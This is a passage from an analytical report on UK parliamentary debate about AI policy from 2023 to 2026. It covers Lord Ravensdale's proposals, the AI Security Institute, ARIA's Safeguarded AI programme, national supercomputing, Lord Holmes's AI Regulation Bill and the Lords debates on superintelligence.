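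Ravensdale asked the minister what plans the government had to scale up its ambitions. Viscount Camrose replied that the government had earmarked £900 million for exascale computing and a shared pool of computers for AI research, announced £100 million of initial funding for the Taskforce, and invested £2.5 billion in AI since 2014. These were all existing commitments, and Camrose left the question about further plans open. Blair and Hague had already considered the £900 million and the £100 million and called them a step in the right direction but too small.

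### What the government built

The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It began inside the science department, so it is a direct test of Ravensdale's claim that placing the work within a department was "simply not going to work".

On the whole, the Institute has worked better than he expected. It managed to hire people from the leading companies, including Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, and Jade Leung, from OpenAI. It tests the most powerful models before their release, according to *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News). *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) credits it with keeping Britain in touch with the US and China as they develop more powerful AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

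Unlike an ordinary unit of civil servants, the Institute has also had the attention of prime ministers. Camrose told the House that the Taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, would report directly to the prime minister as well as to the technology secretary, as Blair and Hague had wanted. In September 2026 the government made Leung vice-chair of the Institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote directly to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November, and Downing Street published the letter the next day. So Ravensdale was wrong that a department could not house the work, but he had a point that the usual arrangements would not be enough.

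Regulation is the missing part of his plan. Companies let the Institute test their models voluntarily, and it cannot order them to change or withhold one. This is close to the separation that Harries recommended, except that there is no separate regulator with those powers. The arrangement may help the Institute get access, because a company has less to fear from showing a model to researchers who can't punish it. But access also depends on the company's goodwill, and a company with something to hide has the most reason to refuse. Taylor describes the Institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder.

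The Institute's funding has also grown. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a package in October partly meant to protect the country from threats, and Hürriyet Daily News reports that it included another £120 million for the Institute. A further £100 million will set up a national laboratory to guard against biological threats. Even if the Institute received the whole £120 million in one year, that would be less than an eighth of the DeepMind budget Ravensdale used for comparison. The gap is a much smaller problem if the aim is to test leading models rather than build them.

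Ministers did not create an ARIA-AI, but ARIA took up AI safety anyway. In 2024 it launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme under David Dalrymple, a mathematician and computer scientist. The programme aims to check an AI system's plans against a mathematical model of the world, so that the system acts only when there is a proof that the risk stays below an agreed limit. Engineers can at least begin to write such a model for something like an electricity grid, but nobody knows how to write one for society as a whole. ARIA exists to fund this kind of ambitious research with a high risk of failure. Dalrymple proposed the programme without a minister having to earmark the money, which supports the government's old argument for letting ARIA choose its own goals.

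Progress on the exascale computer has been slower. The Conservative government chose Edinburgh as the site in October 2023, and Labour shelved the project in August 2024 and revived it in June 2025. *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg* put the commitment at up to £750 million. Builders completed the building's frame in September 2026, according to *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) by EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre. In its autumn newsletter, EPCC (2026) said it was still choosing a supplier and expected the service to start in the first quarter of 2028, about two years later than in the plan that Ravensdale thought too modest. The computer's intended uses include aircraft design, extreme weather and drug discovery, so AI researchers will have to share it.

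Astro Awani's *UK peruntuk AS$1 bilion bangunkan superkomputer nasional dengan AI* (2026), a Malaysian news report, describes a new allocation of £750 million in June 2026 for a national AI supercomputer. *Великобритания создаст национальный суперкомпьютер для ИИ за 750 млн фунтов* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper AiF, places it at the University of Edinburgh and gives a date of 2030. The sum and site match the existing project but the date does not, so it is hard to tell whether this is a separate computer.

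Meanwhile, Britain became able to train a model on GPT-4's scale without an exascale computer. Isambard-AI, which opened in Bristol in July 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and reaches only about a fifth of exascale speed in 64-bit arithmetic. Each chip can perform nearly 10¹⁵ 16-bit calculations a second. At a third of that speed, the whole machine would need about four and a half months to match the computation that Epoch AI estimates went into training GPT-4. Nobody else could use it during that time, and by 2025 there was little reason to want such a model. Kendall also promised to expand the national pool of AI computers twentyfold, with £1 billion of government money. Ravensdale largely got the greater ambition he wanted for public computing.

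### Rules between nations

National research and law can do little about an AI system built in another country. Ravensdale did not address this problem until his closing speech, when he took up Rees's call for enforceable global rules. He agreed with Lord Watson that countries faced "something of a prisoner's dilemma".

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A country that races to build powerful AI gains an advantage if its rival holds back and avoids defeat if its rival also races. Both therefore race, although both would prefer that neither did. Lord Skidelsky described the same problem earlier in the debate, when he said that no state has an incentive to stop funding AI that promises a military advantage.

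Whether this description is right depends on what the winner gets. If the first country to build a superintelligence can't control it, that country gains nothing by winning. Each side would then prefer to hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same, which game theorists call a stag hunt. Watson came close to saying this when he argued that humanity's interests align when AI is uncontrolled. Countries in a stag hunt mainly need reassurance about each other, while those in a prisoner's dilemma also need penalties for cheating. Governments may well disagree about which situation they are in, because they disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

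Ravensdale's proposals could add to the race. He recommended his research body partly because it would give Britain "a unique competitive advantage", and other countries can make the same argument for research bodies of their own.

Ravensdale asked how nations might find common interests, and answered by citing the manifesto that the philosopher Bertrand Russell published in July 1955. Albert Einstein had signed it shortly before his death, and nine other scientists also signed. The signatories warned that hydrogen bombs might end the human race and urged governments to settle disputes peacefully. Ravensdale quoted the manifesto's best-known line, "Remember your humanity, and forget the rest", and said that it had brought together scientists and policymakers "to solve that issue".

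The manifesto's history is less encouraging. No serving politician signed it. It led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 onwards, and some of their discussions contributed to later arms control treaties. But the number of nuclear warheads in the world grew from a few thousand in 1955 to about 70,000 by the mid-1980s. The treaties that eventually helped to reduce them relied on satellites and inspectors as well as goodwill. AI models would be harder for inspectors to count than missiles, because a copy of a model fits on a few disks.

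Ravensdale did not propose an international body to oversee AI. Skidelsky mentioned a plan for a United Nations observatory to monitor good and bad practice, and Harries referred to calls for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Blair and Hague wanted Sentinel, their proposed laboratory, to grow within five years into the technical core of an international regulator. Ravensdale compared his own proposed research body to Sentinel that afternoon but did not mention this international role. He said he looked forward to the government's autumn summit and hoped the King's Speech would include an AI bill "or at least some concrete steps forward".

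## The King's Speech debates, Lord Holmes's bill and later AI debates

The next King's Speech, on 7 November 2023, did not include the AI bill that Ravensdale had hoped for. Ministers put economic growth, health and security first among their aims (Hansard, 2023). On AI, they promised a law on self-driving vehicles and some encouragement for machine learning. Ravensdale had been prepared to accept smaller steps, and the self-driving law, which Parliament passed in May 2024, was one. But it did not address the general-purpose systems he had warned about in July.

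### Ravensdale in the King's Speech debates

Ravensdale spoke on 13 November 2023 in the Lords' debate on the King's Speech, which lasted several days. According to Hansard, he offered "a few remarks on energy" and did not mention AI. He wanted a plan for large nuclear power stations as well as small modular ones, and a law to secure fuel supplies, because Russia dominated uranium processing. He also complained that the King's Speech did not include a planning bill, and said that the environmental statement for the Sizewell C nuclear power station ran to 44,000 pages.

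Other speakers that afternoon came closer to Ravensdale's July themes. The Conservative Lord Lilley, who spoke just before him, cited Nordhaus for the view that the best limit on global warming was nearer 3°C than 2°C, and said ministers knew of no peer-reviewed study predicting human extinction from unchecked climate change. Half an hour later the Bishop of Oxford called climate change and AI "areas of existential risk" and asked the government to include trade unions, universities and faith groups in its talks with technology companies. Ravensdale did not return to Weitzman's argument about extreme outcomes.

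He spoke again on 18 July 2024, the day after the new Labour government's first King's Speech. In Hansard's *King's Speech Debate*, he again discussed planning, nuclear power and Russian fuel, and again did not mention AI. This time he had a planning bill to welcome. He also asked for a legal duty on the Environment Agency and similar bodies to support the UK's net-zero target for greenhouse gas emissions. He argued that environmental regulators looked too narrowly at the land a project would occupy and ignored its wider benefits.

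Lord Ravensdale's approach to AI was also to give existing regulators a new duty, and his energy work provides some evidence for it. In a May 2025 debate (reproduced by Parallel Parliament), he described a Lords committee's inquiry into methane. Four regulators shared responsibility for methane, with overlaps and gaps, and Environment Agency witnesses had told the committee, "we have no statutory duty around methane". A new duty could help there, because the agency already regulated landfill sites and other methane sources. It would help less with general-purpose AI models, which no existing regulator clearly covers.

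### Labour's promise of a law

The 2024 King's Speech contained a more specific promise on AI, which Lord Fairfax quoted on 22 July in Hansard's *King's Speech (4th Day)* (2024). The government committed only to "seek" to legislate to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models", and its list of bills for the session did not include one on AI.

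In opposition, Labour had been firmer about regulating AI. Baroness Twycross told the House in March 2024 that a Labour government would require safety reports from companies developing the most advanced AI. In May Lord Leong said Labour would "urgently introduce binding regulation" and create a regulatory innovation office. The office opened that October, with a remit much wider than AI.

Ministers put off the binding regulation several times, and by mid-2025 they were talking about a broader bill in a later session that would also deal with copyright. In late 2026, UK law still places no binding requirements on the developers of the most powerful models.

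### Lord Holmes's bill

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill on 22 November 2023, two weeks after the King's Speech, without waiting for either government to act. It was a private member's bill, one brought by a member who is not a minister, and few of these become law. He explained its nine clauses on 22 March 2024 at second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles. Hansard's *All 4 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 22nd Mar 2024* (2024) records the debate. The table compares the bill with what Ravensdale had outlined eight months before that debate.

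| Clause | Lord Holmes's bill | Nearest part of Ravensdale's outline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An AI Authority to check whether existing regulators and laws can cope with AI, and to identify gaps | A research body modelled on ARIA |
| 2 | Principles in law, many of them from the White Paper | The White Paper's five principles in law |
| 3 | Sandboxes, in which companies try new products on real customers under supervision | None |
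| 4 | An AI officer in each business, responsible for safe, ethical and unbiased use | None |
| 5 | Labels on AI products, records of the data used in training, and independent audits | None |
| 6 | Consultation with the public | None |
| 7–9 | A broad definition of AI, a power to create offences and fines, and application across the UK | Initial powers for regulators, which he did not specify |

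Ravensdale and Holmes both wanted the principles in law. Holmes argued that if they were good enough for the White Paper, the government should commit to them. Ravensdale's proposed central body would do research, while Holmes's would be fairly small and coordinate existing regulators.

Ravensdale and Holmes had different harms in mind. Holmes, who did not discuss superintelligence, asked the House to imagine an AI system wrongly turning someone down for a job, a loan or a liver transplant. That person's need for somewhere to complain is clear without the work of a national laboratory, and Holmes pointed out that a rejected job applicant had no obvious place to go.

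Lord Holmes's Authority would at least have looked for the gaps between regulators that Ravensdale's outline left open. Lord Young of Cookham, a Conservative, thought this work should go ahead even if the rest of the bill failed. He had looked through the government's papers but found no list of regulators and their responsibilities. Education alone had a department, a schools inspectorate, an exams regulator and a universities regulator, and he wanted to know which of them was monitoring the use of AI to mark papers.

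Holmes's Authority could find a gap, but closing it would have required a minister to make regulations under the bill or Parliament to pass another law. Baroness Kidron quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, as calling the government's approach "all eyes, no hands". Holmes agreed with the criticism, but it also applies, less severely, to his Authority.

The bill also did little about the danger that had most worried Ravensdale. It would not have required a company to have a licence to release a powerful model, or the model to pass a safety test. Its closest provision was for audits. Fairfax supported the bill and spoke at length about extinction, but he asked for a "dedicated, unitary, high-expertise and very well-funded" regulator, whereas Holmes had assured the House that he was proposing nothing "huge" or "cumbersome".

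### The argument about timing

Most speakers welcomed the bill, including those speaking for Labour and the Liberal Democrats. Most of the doubts came from Holmes's own party. Baroness Stowell could not support an AI authority, and feared that extensive rules would protect the largest companies from smaller competitors. Lord Ranger of Northwood thought that a single body could not do all the tasks listed for the Authority. He also objected to the bill's call for "unambiguous health warnings" on AI products, which he thought would make it harder to work with industry and build trust.

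Lord Vaizey of Didcot, another Conservative, said AI could proceed largely through self-regulation, as the internet had with its technical standards. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because skimping on safety tests may help a company get its product out sooner. Companies had a strong reason to follow internet standards, since ignoring them meant being cut off from everyone else's network.

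Viscount Camrose, for the government, mostly argued about timing. He accepted that every country would need legislation once people better understood the risks of the most capable systems, but he said that if Parliament acted too soon, the rules might be ineffective, disproportionate or quickly out of date. He also said that compulsory AI officers were premature even for companies with the most capable systems, and that nobody had shown that labelling worked on a large scale. The objection to labelling was fair for a fake video whose maker wants to deceive people, but it had less force against Holmes's main idea that a business should tell customers when its own product uses AI.

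Camrose shared Ravensdale's premise that government could not regulate well what it did not understand, but he concluded that Parliament should hold off while officials learned more. Holmes asked what anyone would know in twelve months that they didn't know already.

For recruitment and loans, that was a good question, since the harms were familiar and easy to describe. Camrose had a better case on the most capable models, because researchers were still working out how to test them. But he did not explain how ministers would know when they understood enough, and without such a test the same argument could be made every year. Lord Empey, an Ulster Unionist, complained at both second and third reading that the government had lost momentum.

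### What happened to the bill

Nobody proposed an amendment, so the Lords dispensed with the committee stage on 24 April 2024 and passed the bill at third reading on 10 May (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024)). Camrose repeated that the government did not support it. The Commons never debated the bill, and it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended later that month, before the general election.

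Holmes introduced the bill again on 4 March 2025. This first reading was a formality without debate, and UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists no later stage. The bill therefore lapsed when the session ended on 29 April 2026, the day Ravensdale lost his hereditary seat.

Ravensdale did not speak on either bill. He was not on the advance list of speakers that UK Parliament published for the second reading in March 2024, or among the 20 members who spoke that day. Only Holmes, Leong, Camrose and Empey spoke at third reading (Hansard, 2024).

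### The debates on superintelligence

Fairfax secured a debate on superintelligence on 8 January 2026 and urged ministers to protect humanity from risks "including extinction" (Hansard, 2026). He was worried that AI companies were competing to develop superintelligence.

Two weeks later Leong, who had promised urgent regulation while in opposition, answered questions on advanced AI for the government. He told the House that ministers would keep it informed of their work to understand and, "where necessary", mitigate the effects of advanced systems (Hansard, 2026). Camrose had given a similar answer for the previous government in July 2023, when he promised to address such risks "where appropriate".

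Lord Howell of Guildford, a Conservative, suggested to Leong that AI systems might compete instead of cooperating, and that the government could encourage this as a check on their power. Rival systems might expose each other's errors, but the companies behind them would also be rivals and would face the same pressure to hurry that Fairfax feared. Leong began his reply with AI's contribution to productivity and the government's efforts to speed up its adoption.

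On 29 January the House again debated superintelligent AI, including calls for an international moratorium on developing it. These calls went far beyond either Ravensdale's or Holmes's plans, which both assumed that companies would keep building more powerful systems. A moratorium would need a definition of superintelligence that inspectors could apply before anyone had built it.

Camrose, by then out of office, had moved closer to the campaigners. In December 2025 he was among more than 100 parliamentarians supporting a campaign by ControlAI, a non-profit group that wants binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. He favoured international rules that would apply once a model reached a certain level of capability. Its developer would then have to show that it had tested the model and could switch it off. He had already told the House in March 2024 that the most capable systems might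 eventually need binding measures.

### Ravensdale's later speeches and questions

Ravensdale is not recorded as speaking in either of the January debates. The list of his sessions drawn from UK Parliament's official report has no entry for 8 January, and on 29 January it shows him speaking only on an amendment to an English devolution bill. His other sessions between May 2025 and April 2026 were mostly on planning, aviation fuel and devolution, and none was a debate on AI.

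The written questions that UK Parliament lists for him from September 2024 to October 2025 follow a similar pattern, dealing with nuclear power, home energy, building standards, a Midlands rail project and medical isotopes.

He came closest to discussing AI in a speech on nuclear policy on 21 May 2025. He welcomed a more flexible approach to choosing sites for power stations, partly because it would help advanced modular reactors, a newer kind that can supply high-temperature heat as well as electricity. He listed their benefits as "industrial heat, data centre power and fuels production". He said no more about data centres and did not mention AI.

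Other members did connect AI with energy. On 16 April 2026 Earl Russell asked whether demand from data centres would endanger the government's clean power targets. Lord Whitehead, the energy minister, replied that AI was one reason electricity demand would grow, and that this must not prevent the move to clean power (Hansard, 2026). Ravensdale was still a member, but the list of his sessions has no entry for that day.

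He was then out of the House for six weeks, until 12 June, and missed several debates in which he could have spoken about AI. On 19 May, the debate on the new King's Speech covered both energy and technology (Hansard, *King's Speech*, 2026). A debate on AI regulation followed on 4 June, and the next day the Archbishop of Canterbury opened one on AI's effects on "human relationships and society" (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The published lists of his speeches and questions end before his return, so they don't show whether he has spoken about AI since.
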